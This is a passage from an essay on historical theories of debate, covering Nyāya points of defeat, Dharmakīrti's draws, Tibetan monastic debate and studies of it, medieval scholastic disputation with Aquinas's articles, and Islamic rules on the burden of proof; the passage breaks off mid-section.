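Vātsyāyana uses one argument to illustrate several points of defeat. A proponent says that sound is not eternal because we perceive it with the senses, as we do a pot. The opponent objects that we also perceive cowness with the senses, which all cows share and which the Nyāya school considered eternal. This is a good objection, and the proponent can lose in different ways. If he grants that the pot may be eternal too, he has damaged his thesis. If he claims that sound is not eternal and is limited in extent, he has shifted his thesis. If he asks who ever said that sound wasn't eternal, he has renounced his thesis.

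The full list falls into six groups:

| What the debater does | Points of defeat |
|---|---|
| Changes or undermines his position | Damaging, shifting, contradicting or renouncing the thesis; shifting the reason; departing from a doctrine he has accepted |
| Speaks irrelevantly or unintelligibly | Shifting the topic; uttering meaningless sounds; saying what nobody can understand; stringing together unconnected words; giving the parts of a proof in the wrong order |
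| Says too little or too much | Leaving out part of the proof; adding a superfluous reason or example; repeating himself needlessly |
| Fails to respond | Not restating the other side's argument; not understanding it; having no answer; breaking off with an excuse |
| Mishandles an accusation | Conceding a fault by accusing the other side of the same one; overlooking a real fault; alleging a fault that isn't there |
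| Argues from a bad reason | Giving a pseudo-reason, which only looks as if it supports the thesis |

A debater shifts the topic if, for example, somebody asks him for a reason and he explains the grammar of the word "reason" instead. He breaks off with an excuse if he says that he has business elsewhere and will answer later. He breaks the rule against unintelligible speech if he says something three times and neither his opponent nor the audience understands it. Caraka had recommended long, obscure sentences against a weak opponent, but a debater who used them could lose under this rule.

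When a debater overlooks an opponent's real fault, neither of them will mention it, because the one who missed it doesn't know about it and the one who committed it has no reason to confess. Vātsyāyana says the assembly has to point it out, since nobody would expose his own shame.

Shah observes in *Indian Logic Part 03* that most of the twenty-two faults can occur only in a live debate, because a writer can look up an answer or cross out a repetition. This makes some of the rules look harsh if the aim is truth. The proponent in the debate about sound could escape the objection by adding to his reason that sound belongs to a class of things as well as being perceptible, since cowness does not belong to a class. But he would lose for shifting his reason. The rule stops debaters from changing their arguments every time somebody refutes them, but it also penalises anyone who learns from an objection.

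The Nyāya authors dropped most of the list when the aim was truth. Vātsyāyana infers from the definition of discussion that participants may still charge each other with saying too little, saying too much and giving pseudo-reasons. Keśava Miśra, writing in about the thirteenth century, adds departing from an accepted doctrine and counts five kinds of pseudo-reason separately, which makes eight faults in total. Most of the remaining faults concern whether the proof works.

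### Dharmakīrti's draws

The Buddhist critic Dharmakīrti replaced the twenty-two points of defeat with two. A proponent is at fault if he says something that does not help to prove his thesis, and an opponent is at fault if he does not point out a real fault. Jayanta replied that these two only repeat the Nyāya school's existing general definition, under which every point of defeat comes from misunderstanding or failing to understand. He said the twenty-two points were meant as illustrations of this definition, not a complete list.

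Shah sides with Dharmakīrti, arguing that a debater who has given a pseudo-reason has already lost, so no further list of faults is needed. But the long list is easier to apply, because almost anyone can tell that a debater has gone silent or changed his thesis, while recognizing an unsound proof takes a good logician.

A fault did not always mean defeat for Dharmakīrti. Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's interpretation of nigrahasthāna (2)*, works out the six possible results:

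| The proponent's proof | What the opponent does | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Alleges no fault | – | The proponent wins |
| Sound | Alleges a false fault | The proponent rebuts the charge | The proponent wins |
| Sound | Alleges a false fault | The proponent cannot rebut it | Draw |
| Faulty | Shows the real fault | – | The opponent wins |
| Faulty | Alleges no fault | – | Draw |
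| Faulty | Alleges a false fault | – | Draw |

A proponent with a sound proof can fail to win if he leaves his opponent's mistake uncorrected, because Dharmakīrti defines victory as explaining the truth to somebody else. The explanation is also for the witnesses. Sasaki translates a passage in which Dharmakīrti says that even if the opponent doesn't understand a good argument, other people should not be left with a misunderstanding.

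These rules discourage the proponent from bluffing. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the proponent has only a faulty proof, whose fault the opponent will spot three times in ten. If an unnoticed fault counted as a win, presenting the proof would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Under Dharmakīrti's rules, an unnoticed fault leads only to a draw, so the average is −0.3. In the earlier model of cheating, this corresponds to a reward of zero for a successful trick.

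The opponent has less reason to be honest. If he faces a sound proof and says nothing, he loses. If he alleges a false fault, he gets a draw whenever the proponent can't answer. Suppose a loss counts as −1 and a draw as 0, and the proponent can answer six times in ten. A false charge is then worth −0.6 on average, compared with −1 for silence. An opponent who wants above all not to lose should therefore always allege something, whether or not he believes it. Nobody can win by a trick under these rules, but an opponent can still use one to avoid losing. Dharmakīrti would say that the well-educated people he had in mind don't want to avoid defeat this way, but then the rules depend partly on the debaters' character.

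When the opponent alleges no fault, the result depends on the judge. The proponent wins if his proof is sound and draws if it is faulty, so the judge has to notice any fault that the opponent missed. If the same bad argument fools them both, the judge will award the proponent a win instead of a draw.

### Four answers and sixteen faults in Tibet

Tibetan scholars adopted Dharmakīrti's theory and argued about how far they could change it. *Who Deserves to Be Punished During a Formal Debate* (Jamtsho, 2026) compares two of these scholars. Tshurtön Shönnu Senge (about 1150–1210) belonged to a tradition willing to add to the Indian rules, but his pupil Sakya Paṇḍita (1182–1251) wanted to keep to them.

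Sakya Paṇḍita's tradition allows a defender four answers when the opponent draws a consequence from his position. A well-known exercise for beginners shows how they work. The defender says that every colour is red. The opponent replies that the colour of a white conch shell must then be red, because it is a colour.

| Permitted answer | What it means | What it costs this defender |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | He accepts the consequence. | He has to say that white is red. |
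| "Unestablished" | The reason is not true of the subject. | He has to say that white is not a colour. |
| "Uncertain" | The reason does not guarantee the conclusion. | He gives up the claim that every colour is red. |
| "Contradictory" | The reason rules the conclusion out. | He has to say that no colour is red, which also gives up his claim. |

Each answer loses the defender something because his thesis is false. The brothers in Plato's *Euthydemus* also left Cleinias with no safe answer, but only by forbidding him to question their inferences. Here the defender may always say that a step doesn't follow. If the opponent argued that a dog is your father because it is a father and is yours, "uncertain" would be a complete reply.

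Tshurtön listed sixteen ways to lose. Six apply to the proponent. He loses if he refuses to state a thesis when asked, states an unsuitable one, or states one at the wrong point in the debate. He also loses if, when he has to prove it, he gives no reason, gives something that isn't a reason, or gives a proof that is out of place. The opponent has six matching faults. He loses if he agrees to ask questions but then asks none, asks unsuitable ones, or asks them at the wrong point. He also loses if he later states no faults, alleges faults that don't exist, or raises faults that are out of place. Anyone who doesn't pay attention also loses, including the arbiter.

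Three more faults apply only to the arbiter. He loses if he gives no judgment when the debaters disagree, judges wrongly, or gives a judgment that is out of place. Tshurtön acknowledged that the treatises did not seem to mention any of this.

Sakya Paṇḍita cut the sixteen points of defeat to four. A proponent loses by leaving out part of his proof or by stating something that isn't part of it. An opponent loses by not stating the fault in the proof or by stating something that isn't a fault. He argued that any point on a longer list either falls under one of these four or isn't a genuine point of defeat.

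His objection to the longer list was also about authority. Jamtsho explains that accusing somebody of making something up was a serious charge in a culture where philosophers worked by commenting on authoritative texts. Tshurtön had even rejected two of Dharmakīrti's own arguments. Sakya Paṇḍita compared people who used Dharmakīrti's system to refute Dharmakīrti to monkeys that "scatter excrement" on the trees they live in. The insult doesn't show that their refutations were wrong. If Dharmakīrti's standards of proof are good, somebody could use them to find a mistake in his work.

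### Can a judge lose?

Sakya Paṇḍita argued that an arbiter cannot be defeated, because allowing it would have absurd consequences. Jamtsho takes him to mean a regress in which every arbiter would need another to judge him, so no verdict would be final. But Jamtsho also asks why an arbiter who accepted the role and failed in it should escape all censure.

The regress shows only that some verdict has to be final. A monastery could let a senior scholar review the arbiter's verdict and allow no further appeal. Some faults don't take a better judge to detect, since anybody in the courtyard can see when the arbiter has given no verdict or hasn't been listening. Showing that his verdict is wrong is harder, because it takes someone who understands the question better than he does, and that person might have made a better arbiter.

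Under Tshurtön's rules, an arbiter loses if he judges wrongly or gives no verdict. Together, these penalties give him a reason to work out who is right, provided that somebody can tell when he is wrong. If he lost only by judging wrongly, he would do best to give no verdict in difficult cases, and if he lost only by giving no verdict, he could guess.

Sakya Paṇḍita wrote that worldly people think of victory and defeat as gaining and losing rank, while the wise think of them as adopting and abandoning philosophical positions. On the second view, losing does little harm to a debater who gains a better belief. Sakya Paṇḍita also noted that some kings imposed both kinds of defeat.

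### Debate in the courtyard today

Monks in the Gelug school, one of the four main schools of Tibetan Buddhism, still debate daily. In the usual form, a defender sits on the ground and must keep his position consistent, while a challenger stands over him, looks for contradictions, and claps as he makes each point. These debates normally have no arbiter. When the challenger thinks he has caught the defender in a contradiction, he shouts "the three spheres", which means that the defender has accepted the reason, accepted that it guarantees the conclusion, and accepted the opposite of the conclusion. The onlookers often join in.

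*Inter-brain Synchronization in the Practice of Tibetan Monastic Debate* (van Vugt, Pollock and colleagues, 2020) reports that monks at Sera Jey, a large Gelug monastery in southern India, debate for about five hours a day on at least 250 days a year. After thirteen to sixteen years of training, a monk may have spent 16,250 to 20,000 hours debating. Students first memorise the texts they will debate. They then hold "counting debates", in which they go over the definitions and lists in a text, followed by "logic debates", in which the challenger tries to expose inconsistencies. The monasteries also use debate as an examination. A candidate for the geshe degree, the highest in the Gelug curriculum, sits as defender and takes questions from other scholars in front of the assembled monks.

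The challenger has the easier role. *Cultural Ripples and Brain Waves* (Moye, 2023) includes an analysis of videos of 54 debates at Sera Jey, each rated by at least two observers. Defenders got into difficulty more often than challengers. The monks had predicted this because the defender can't choose the topic and the challenger can steer towards a text that the defender hasn't memorised well. In the counting debates the two sides mostly agreed, while in the logic debates they spent about as much time disagreeing as agreeing. The observers had to guess what the debaters were thinking, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

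A Tibetan challenger, like the wrangler in the Nyāya scheme, attacks without having to defend a thesis. But everyone knows that attacking is his job, so he can argue against a doctrine he believes without deceiving anybody. If he then has to take his turn as the defender, who sits on the ground, he has the wrangler's unfair advantage only temporarily.

Ethnographers disagree about the spirit in which monks debate. Georges Dreyfus, who trained in these monasteries before becoming an academic, says that Tibetan debates "aim at maximizing the rationality" of what the participants say. He thinks the clapping and theatrics keep people interested in a practice many would otherwise find boring. Daniel Perdue says its purposes include greater compassion and gentleness. Others have seen more aggression. Moye reports that Jeffrey Hopkins, another scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, has described struggles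 for intellectual dominance, and that the anthropologist Michael Lempert found ritualised aggression common during a long stay at Sera. Lempert argues that this aggression helps keep order and solidarity in the monastery. Since the early 2000s, conservative monasteries such as Sera Jey have begun to reform these customs, partly because of the Dalai Lama's views.

### What have psychologists measured?

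Van Vugt and colleagues recorded the brain activity of both debaters at once with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. Their exploratory study covered 26 debates, and a more controlled one covered 54 debates on a single topic, with about fifty beginners and fifty experienced monks. The "beginners" had an average of 5.3 years of training, because less advanced students had not yet studied the topic.

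In both studies, frontal theta, a slow rhythm over the front of the brain that psychologists often associate with absorption in a task, grew stronger during the debates. The increase was larger in experienced monks, though in the controlled study the difference fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis. Another rhythm was more synchronised between the two debaters' brains when they agreed than when they disagreed. The evidence for this was weak in the exploratory study but strong in the controlled one. The exploratory study also found a correlation between absorption and synchrony, which the controlled study did not find.

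These signals are hard to interpret. The researchers had no behavioural measure of absorption, and they admit that the theta rhythm might reflect effort or fatigue. Experienced debaters have also been monks for longer, so debate may not explain why they differ from beginners. Even if the interpretation is right, two people can be absorbed in an argument and agree on a falsehood.

Tests of reasoning bear more directly on what debate teaches. Moye and his colleagues expected experienced monks to do better than novices and about as well as Western students. Instead, the students clearly outperformed both groups on two memory tasks and a logic task. Novices did better than experienced monks on the memory tasks, and the experienced monks' slight advantage in logic was not statistically significant.

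Moye argues that the tasks were unfair to the monks, who train on meaningful texts and spoken arguments. This is convincing for the task of remembering locations on a screen. It explains less about the logic task, which was the closest to what the monks do every day. If years of debate greatly improved reasoning in general, we would expect experienced monks to do clearly better than novices on the logic task, since it was unfamiliar to both. The result fits better with the view that debate builds a skill that applies mainly to the kind of material people practise on.

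Monastic debate may have emotional benefits. In *Transformative Power of Monastic Debate and Analytical Meditation*, van Vugt and Mishra report preliminary results that experienced monks had fewer negative emotions than beginners, by their own account, and regulated their emotions better in some respects. People who learned monastic debate for a month also reported improvements, but the researchers had not found a suitable control group, so any new social activity might have had the same effect. Shame also counted as a negative emotion in the questionnaires, although many Asian communities value it.

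### Discovery or mastery of doctrine?

Much of this training is about mastering doctrine. The topics come from Buddhist philosophy, and a defender has to be consistent with the canonical texts as well as with himself. In an example from Perdue, a defender loses a debate and learns something that was already in his textbook. He says that the terms "direct perceiver" and "valid cogniser" apply to exactly the same things. The challenger denies this and asks for a reason. According to Buddhist theory the challenger is right, because inference also produces valid cognition, and somebody who infers a fire from smoke has not perceived the fire.

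He may still understand it much better than if he had only read it. Some monks told Moye and his colleagues that they gained new insights when an opponent questioned something they had never thought to doubt. Years of looking for inconsistencies could also turn up problems in the doctrine, such as two authoritative texts that conflict. Tshurtön's disagreements with Dharmakīrti show that a scholar trained in this system could reject an argument by one of its founders.

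Debaters have a much harder time discovering that a basic doctrine is false. If a challenger shows that a defender's answer conflicts with scripture, the defender loses, even if he replies that the scripture is wrong. The monks say that debate gives them confidence in Buddhist philosophy itself. Like confidence in the views that survived Socrates' questioning, theirs is reasonable only where a doctrine could have failed, for example because challengers were free to derive contradictions from it. Even thousands of hours of debate add very little evidence for doctrines that no defender may deny.

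## What did the master's verdict add to the medieval disputation?

Universities in medieval Europe, like the Tibetan monasteries, expected debaters to respect religious doctrine, but the universities ended their debates with a verdict from a master, a teacher with full rights in his faculty. The master gave his own answer to the disputed question, explained his reasons, and replied to the arguments he had rejected. Medieval writers called this verdict the determination.

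In 1985 the historian Bernardo Bazán proposed a definition of the disputed question that centres on the master. He described it as a regular form of teaching, training and research, over which a master presided. Participants brought opposing arguments, from reason and from authority, to bear on a theoretical or practical problem. The master then had to reach a solution, which confirmed him in his office. Montanos Ferrin's *Un aspecto de la actividad escolástica medieval y su regulación universitaria* quotes a medieval definition, from a treatise attributed to Thomas Aquinas, that mentions only an opponent and a respondent, one of whom reasons with the other to show something. That would also describe Aristotle's game, so Bazán's definition better explains what was new in the universities.

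### How the disputed question worked

Medieval teachers mostly taught by reading an authoritative text aloud and explaining it. Chenu (1963) traces the disputed question to the points where this became difficult, such as contradictions between two authorities. In about 1120 Peter Abelard, a logician and theologian who taught in Paris, collected such conflicts among Christian writers in his *Sic et Non* ("Yes and No"). He left readers to resolve them because he believed that doubt leads to inquiry and inquiry to truth. Later teachers turned even undisputed beliefs into questions. A theologian would ask whether God exists in order to understand the belief better, not because he doubted it.

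By the end of the twelfth century, disputations had become separate from lectures. A papal legate set rules for both in 1215, in the first surviving statutes of the University of Paris, as Novikoff describes in *The Medieval Culture of Disputation* (2013). According to Chenu, an ordinary disputation in the theology faculty went like this:

1. The master in charge chose a question and announced it in advance. His colleagues cancelled their lectures that morning. The faculty's bachelors, advanced students who were training to become masters, had to attend.
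2. Other masters raised objections first, then the bachelors, and sometimes the students.
3. The master's own bachelor answered the objections, with help from the master if he needed it.
4. On the next day when he could lecture, the master put the objections in order and added a few arguments for his own view. He then explained that view and answered each objection to it.

Only a master could give the final verdict on a question, which was called determining it. The surviving written disputed questions come from this last stage, so they record the master's account of the argument and leave out much of what people said on the day.

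Twice a year, near Christmas and Easter, a master could also hold a quodlibetal disputation (from the Latin *de quolibet*, "about anything"), in which the audience chose the questions. At these sessions Aquinas had to say whether an angel can move between two places without passing through the space between them, whether a monk who eats meat commits a mortal sin, and whether a seller must tell the buyer about a defect. Some questioners were curious, while others hoped to make the master contradict himself or take a position on a subject he would rather avoid. Many masters held only one such disputation or none.

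People also disputed for practice. An early thirteenth-century tract that Novikoff quotes distinguishes disputing to gain knowledge from disputing as an exercise, in which debaters reason from assumptions they need not believe. The logic games called *obligationes* were exercises of this kind.

### One article by Aquinas

Aquinas (about 1225–1274) was a Dominican friar who taught in Paris and Italy. Like other medieval authors, he often wrote in units called articles, which keep the order of a determination. Pope Gregory the Great had written that Saint Benedict, the founder of the Benedictine monks, once saw the whole world in a vision. A short article in Aquinas's *Quaestiones Quodlibetales* is about whether Benedict also saw God's essence, meaning God as he is in himself.

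1. Two objections say that he did. Gregory remarks, in telling the story, that all creation seems small to a soul that sees its Creator, and to see God is to see his essence. Gregory also says that Benedict saw the world in the divine light, and God's light is God himself.
2. A contrary authority says that he didn't. According to the Gospel of John, nobody has ever seen God, and a standard commentary explains that no one living in mortal flesh can see God's essence.
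3. Aquinas answers that a person can see God's essence only if he is dead to this life, or so cut off from his senses that he can't tell whether he is in his body. Benedict was neither, because during the vision he called somebody else to come and look.
4. Aquinas then replies to the objections. Gregory was arguing from a comparison. If creation looks small to those who see God's essence, it is no surprise that a lesser divine light let Benedict see more than people usually do. And "God's light" can mean either God himself or a light that comes from him, which is what it means here.

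The commentary cited as the contrary authority rules out everyone in mortal flesh, but Aquinas allows an exception for people who have lost touch with their senses, as Saint Paul seems to have done. So he needs a fact about Benedict to settle the question, and he finds it in the same story that the objections quote.

Aquinas's reply about light resolves an ambiguity. His other reply is less convincing, because Gregory was describing Benedict when he made his remark about a soul that sees its Creator. De Wulf, in *History of Medieval Philosophy*, says that scholastic authors were so anxious to find support for their theses that they risked misrepresenting the texts they cited. The article at least makes it easy to check for misrepresentation, because Gregory's words appear a few lines above Aquinas's reading of them.

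The next article is about whether Christ has two sonships, one as the son of God and one as the son of Mary. One argument on the contrary side is that he is one son and must therefore have one sonship. Aquinas agrees that there is only one real sonship but rejects this argument, pointing out that an apple is one thing although it has both a colour and a taste. The University of Notre Dame's *The structure of a medieval quaestio* states that the contrary authority usually suggests the view the master will defend. Chenu insists that it only presents the other alternative, and Aquinas's rejection of the one-son argument supports Chenu's reading. A master who took the form seriously also had to examine bad arguments for his own conclusion.

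According to Chenu, masters rarely rejected an opposing argument outright, but usually drew a distinction that showed how far it was right. Aquinas does this even with the joke question of whether truth is stronger than wine, a king or a woman, which Moonan translates in *Aquinas’s Quodlibet XII, qu. 14*. The objections say that wine changes a man most, that kings can make men risk death, and that women rule even kings. Aquinas grants that wine has the most power over the body, women over the desires of the senses, and kings over practical affairs, while truth has the most power over theoretical thought. He ranks theoretical thought highest and concludes that truth is the strongest. But he had promised to compare the four by how much they change the human heart, and ranking theoretical thought highest does not show that truth changes the heart most.

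An article therefore requires its author to write down opposing arguments and say what is wrong with each one, but it can't make him choose the strongest. In a live disputation, other people supplied the objections and could notice if the master weakened them when he gave his verdict a few days later. When Aquinas wrote his *Summa theologiae*, a textbook in the same form, he had to select the objections himself. Giving the other side plenty of space doesn't guarantee a fair debate either. Novikoff describes an anonymous French poem in which a Jew and a Christian dispute. The Jew speaks 205 of the 432 lines and argues intelligently, but then he asks for baptism, as any reader of the time would have expected.

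### The master's incentives

In the first session the master mostly listened, and the thesis could survive even if his bachelor argued badly. The delay before the second session gave the master time to think. In a fourteenth-century sermon, the devil disguises himself as a student and defeats Albert the Great, Aquinas's teacher, with three arguments Albert can't answer. Albert paces his cell that night until a voice tells him what to say, and he wins the next day. He would have lost on the first day in Aristotle's game, or under the Nyāya rule against having no answer. A second session can distinguish a view that has no defence from one whose defender hasn't thought of the defence yet.

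The master's review also makes tricks less worthwhile. The trick in the earlier example had a 30 per cent chance of exposure and was worth 0.4 on average. If the master also catches 80 per cent of the tricks that the debaters miss, that trick succeeds only 14 per cent of the time and is worth 0.14 − 0.86, or −0.72. This depends on the master wanting to catch it. If he catches only 20 per cent of the tricks that help his own view, such a trick succeeds 56 per cent of the time and is still worth 0.12.

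The master also had to give reasons. McPike (2019), in *Aquinas on the use of reason vs. authority*, translates a quodlibetal article in which Aquinas explains why. When theologians dispute to remove doubt about whether something is so, they should cite authorities that the other side accepts, such as the Old Testament with Jews. With people who accept no authority, they must use natural reason. A disputation in the schools aims instead to help students understand how the answer is true. If the master cited only authorities, a student would be sure of the answer but "would acquire no knowledge or understanding and would depart empty".

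This rule gives students an argument to examine, which a verdict without reasons would not. But Aquinas assumes that the master is explaining a truth he already has. In the article on Christ's sonship, he calls one view erroneous and adds that Church councils had condemned it. He considered arguments from human authority the weakest kind and arguments from divine revelation the strongest, so he could contradict Aristotle but not the Bible.

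People could speak more freely about doctrine in a disputation than in a lecture. Stephen Langton, a Paris master, wrote that a lecturer must not say there are three omnipotents, because that sounds like three gods. Somebody could say it in a disputation, taking "omnipotent" as an adjective that applies to each person of the Trinity.

Bertrand Russell thought doctrine made the exercise worthless. He complained that Aquinas knew the truth before he started, and that finding arguments for a conclusion given in advance is special pleading. Davies (2002), in *Aquinas and the Academic Life*, replies that Russell himself spent 360 pages proving that 1 + 1 = 2, and that the quality of the arguments is what matters.

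Davies is right about the arguments, because a reader can check them whatever the author believed beforehand. But a master's verdict is no evidence of the truth if he would have given it whatever the objectors said. The comparison with arithmetic also helps Aquinas less than Davies suggests, because anyone can check that 1 + 1 = 2 by counting. Aquinas's verdict on Benedict's vision is more informative than his verdict on sonship, since he cites no council on what Benedict saw and seems to have been free to decide either way.

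The master had personal interests too. As judge, he was also teaching his own students, and in an ordinary disputation he had chosen the question. Montanos Ferrin notes that masters used disputations to display their talent and drew students away from their colleagues. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century Franciscan philosopher, accused some masters of tearing apart every view that disagreed with their own dogmas.

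Rivalry between masters was also a safeguard, because a colleague who wanted to embarrass a master had a reason to look for objections that the master's students had missed or were too polite to raise. John Peckham, the Franciscans' master in Paris, sharply attacked Aquinas's account of the soul and body in front of the other masters. Quodlibets added to this pressure because the master couldn't avoid a difficult subject by choosing another one. None of this helped expose errors that all the masters shared.

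### Wrangling or joint inquiry?

Complaints about disputation are almost as old as the universities. In the mid-thirteenth century Haimeric de Vari, chancellor of the University of Paris, compared disputing professors to fighting cocks. Vincent of Beauvais, a Dominican encyclopedist of the same period, said that hardly one disputant in many thousands was modest. Another writer complained that masters stayed up all night solving questions they should have despised. The master's determination evidently didn't stop people from wanting to win, perhaps because a master's reputation depended on how well he performed.

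Renaissance humanists, who wanted to revive the learning of Greece and Rome, turned these complaints into a case against medieval education as a whole. The Spanish humanist Juan Luis Vives mocked students in 1531 for disputing before dinner, during dinner and after dinner. John Locke was still complaining in 1690 of "learned gibberish" and of clever people trapped in endless disputes about unintelligible terms.

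Many recent historians are more sympathetic to disputation. Olga Weijers describes it as a collective search for truth in which people examined both sides thoroughly and were willing to accept a better argument. Brian Lawn traced the disputed question beyond theology to medicine and natural science. Novikoff argues that Locke underestimated his debt to scholastic training, because later critics of the scholastic curriculum relied on the method of argument they had learned from it. He also shows how disputation influenced music, poetry and public life.

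The better evidence for Weijers's view is in the texts, which show masters like Aquinas conceding points to the losing side or rejecting bad arguments for their own. Novikoff's evidence of influence is weaker because it shows that people enjoyed disputations and learned from them, but crowds also enjoy contests fought only to win. Able masters wrote the texts and had time to revise them, while the critics were describing what they saw in the hall, so both accounts may be accurate.

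Neither side's evidence settles whether disputation was a good way to find things out. It suited questions that people could answer by removing an ambiguity or reconciling two texts, but was much less useful when none of the participants knew the relevant facts. Chenu, who admired the thirteenth-century masters, says that later physicians came to study the *Canon* of Avicenna, a standard medical textbook, instead of the human body, and resisted new discoveries in anatomy.

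Chenu also thinks the form itself decayed. Later textbooks began with a thesis and listed objections to it, whereas a medieval article began with an open question. But disputation continued after its reputation declined. The Jesuits' plan of studies, in the *Letter of Transmission of the Ratio of 1599*, still prescribes two hours of disputation a week in strict syllogisms, and instructs the teacher to stop the discussion when the objectors have nothing new to say. Some universities still held disputations in the eighteenth century.

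René Descartes said that he called his 1641 book *Meditations* instead of *Disputations* because he wanted readers who would think the subject through with him. Yet before publishing it, he had the manuscript sent to other philosophers and theologians and printed their objections with his replies. He had the last word, as a medieval master did, but his objectors had written their arguments themselves, and readers could compare them with his answers.

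## How did Islamic theorists divide the burden of proof?

A medieval disputation ended with the master's own answer, but Islamic theorists worked out rules that can end a debate without such an answer. The rules determine which debater has the burden of proof at each point. The mature form of this theory is called *ādāb al-baḥth wa-l-munāẓara*, roughly "the proper conduct of inquiry and disputation".

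### From legal disputes to a general method

Muslim scholars disputed about law, theology and grammar from Islam's first centuries, and by about 900 they were writing full treatises on how to debate. They usually called this art *jadal*, or dialectic. *Argumentation and Arabic Philosophy of Language* (Rahman and Young, 2022) describes how it developed furthest in law, where jurists had to extend rulings to cases that scripture does not mention. For instance, scripture forbids grape wine but does not mention date wine. A jurist might argue that God forbade grape wine because it intoxicates, and that date wine intoxicates too. His opponent could then ask how he knows that intoxication is the reason. Abū Isḥāq al-Shīrāzī, an eleventh-century jurist, required the ruling to apply whenever the supposed reason is present and to lapse whenever it is absent. Intoxication passes this test, since Muslims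 may use wine that has turned to vinegar and no longer intoxicates.

Some manuals of al-Shīrāzī's time list well over three hundred moves. Scholars in Central Asia later reduced them to a few logical ones. Pehlivan (2024), in *Z al-Kufa do al-Samarqand, z al-Samarqand do Stambułu*, traces a chain of teachers that ends with Shams al-Dīn al-Samarqandī (died 1322), who turned this simplified legal dialectic into a method for any subject. Pehlivan also finds the method strikingly similar to Indian ones, though he shows no direct link. Scholars wrote some fifty commentaries and glosses on al-Samarqandī's short treatise, and the subject became a standard part of teaching in Islamic colleges, according to *Introduction to Munazara*.

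Al-Samarqandī wrote that the purpose of disputation is to make clear what is correct, though later authors often wrote "what is true" instead. Some of them thought this purpose distinguished disputation from *jadal*. The philosopher Ibn Sīnā (Avicenna) had earlier contrasted discussion that seeks truth with *jadal*, which he said aims only to persuade an opponent and may use dubious means. Saçaklızâde, an Ottoman scholar who died in 1732, also said that *jadal* is more concerned with winning. Young (2022), in *Responses to ADAB Team's Preliminary Questions*, thinks this is unfair to the jurists, one of whom called *jadal* the way to tell truth from absurdity. He knows of no Muslim theorist who deliberately designed a method for winning. If he is right, these theorists differ from the Nyāya school, which recognized debate for victory as a separate kind of debate.

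### Three ways to attack a proof

Taşköprüzade (1495–1561), who served as a judge in Istanbul, set out the rules in a short handbook, which *The Art of Debate in Islam* (Arif 2020) translates. The proponent states his thesis and gives a proof if the opponent asks for one. If he is only reporting somebody else's view, the opponent can ask him to show that the report is accurate but can't make him defend the view. If the view is his own, the opponent has three ways to attack.

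| What the opponent does | What he has to provide | What the proponent must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Denies a premise (*munāqaḍa*) | Nothing, though he may give a reason for doubt | Prove the premise, or show that it is evident or already granted |
| Faults the whole proof (*naqḍ*) | A case in which the same proof gives a false conclusion, or some other absurdity, such as circular reasoning | Explain the case away, or give another proof |
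| Offers a counter-proof (*muʿāraḍa*) | A proof of the opposite thesis | Take over as opponent and attack the counter-proof |

Islamic theorists required the defender to prove his own thesis, and the attacker could begin by just asking for reasons. In Aristotle's debates, the questioner had to build a whole argument from the answerer's concessions.

Saçaklızâde gives an example from an old quarrel between philosophers, who thought the world had always existed, and theologians, who thought it had a beginning. The proponent is a philosopher:

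1. Every effect of an eternal being is eternal.
2. The world is an effect of an eternal being, namely God.
3. So the world is eternal.

Saçaklızâde's opponent only faults this proof. The other moves here are added to show how a full debate might go.

The theologian first denies premise 1. He adds that an eternal God might have chosen when to create, but he doesn't have to prove that God did. The philosopher now has to prove the premise, so he argues that when a cause has everything it needs, its effect can't be delayed, and that God never lacked anything.

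Next the theologian faults the proof by arguing that this morning's rain is also an effect of an eternal being, so by the same reasoning the rain would be eternal, which is absurd. He had to supply this counterexample, and the philosopher now has to answer it. The philosopher replies that the rain, unlike the world, could not exist until other events had happened. He therefore limits premise 1 to effects that need nothing except the eternal being.

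Finally, the theologian says that even if this proof looks sound, there is another for the opposite thesis. He argues that the world changes, and whatever changes had a beginning, so the world had a beginning. The two men now exchange roles. The philosopher may simply deny that whatever changes had a beginning, and the theologian has to prove it. If he can't, his counter-proof fails and the philosopher wins.

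In Young's outline of a typical session, the failure of the counter-proof vindicates the original thesis. This is too strong if it means the thesis is true, because another theologian might have a better counter-proof. Faulting a proof also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The case of the rain leaves open whether the world is eternal for some other reason. Like a Socratic refutation, it also doesn't show which premise is false unless the two sides agree about the others. Here they agree that God causes both the world and the rain, so the fault must lie in premise 1.

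The rules also distinguish refuting a reason for doubting a premise from proving the premise. Suppose the philosopher answers the first attack by proving that God did not choose when to create. This refutes the theologian's reason for doubting premise 1, but the premise is still unproved, and the theologian may have other reasons to doubt it. If P is the premise and S is the reason for doubting it, S entails not-P. But refuting S proves P only if not-P also entails S, so that P could be false only if S were true. Taşköprüzade therefore lets a proponent refute S instead of proving P only when S and not-P are equivalent.

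### Forbidden moves

An opponent commits usurpation (*ghaṣb*) if he tries to prove a premise false before the proponent has argued for it. The rule forbids him to do more than he has to, and Taşköprüzade explains that usurpation could lead to an "unruly clash" (Arif's translation). If a theologian volunteers a proof against a philosopher's premise, for example, the philosopher can spend the debate criticizing that proof and never defend the premise. The rule hardly restricts an honest opponent, because he can give the same considerations as reasons for doubt, and he may offer a full proof once the proponent has argued for the premise.

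Obstinacy (*mukābara*) includes denying something evident and rejecting a whole proof without giving a reason. Al-Jurjānī, the author of a well-known dictionary of technical terms, also defines it as disputing to silence an opponent rather than to bring out the truth. Onlookers can only guess at that motive, as with envy in Jayanta's comedy.

Scholars disagreed about the order in which an opponent should attack an argument. Sadek, Oruç and colleagues compare three proposals in *Towards a Munāẓara-Inspired Ethical Argumentation and Debate Model*. Al-Jurjānī would have the opponent deny premises, then fault the proof, then offer a counter-proof. Mullā Ḥanafī puts faulting the proof first, and Saçaklızâde puts it last. Al-Jurjānī's order starts with the mildest attack, which gives the proponent a chance to notice weak premises before facing harsher ones. Sadek and colleagues suggest that Mullā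 Ḥanafī's order suits people who share few beliefs, because they can look for bad reasoning before they reach a deadlock over premises.

All three agree that a counter-proof shouldn't come first, and Young gives two reasons. Opening with one would deprive the proponent of the chance to present his full case. Attacks that come late in the order also often take earlier points for granted, so an opponent who says "even if your proof looks sound" may have accepted premises nobody tested.

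### Why the debate has to end

Denying a premise takes so little effort that an opponent could try to do it forever. If every proof has two premises and the opponent denies them all, the proponent must give two more proofs in the first round, four in the second, eight in the third, and so on, which makes 62 additional proofs after five rounds.

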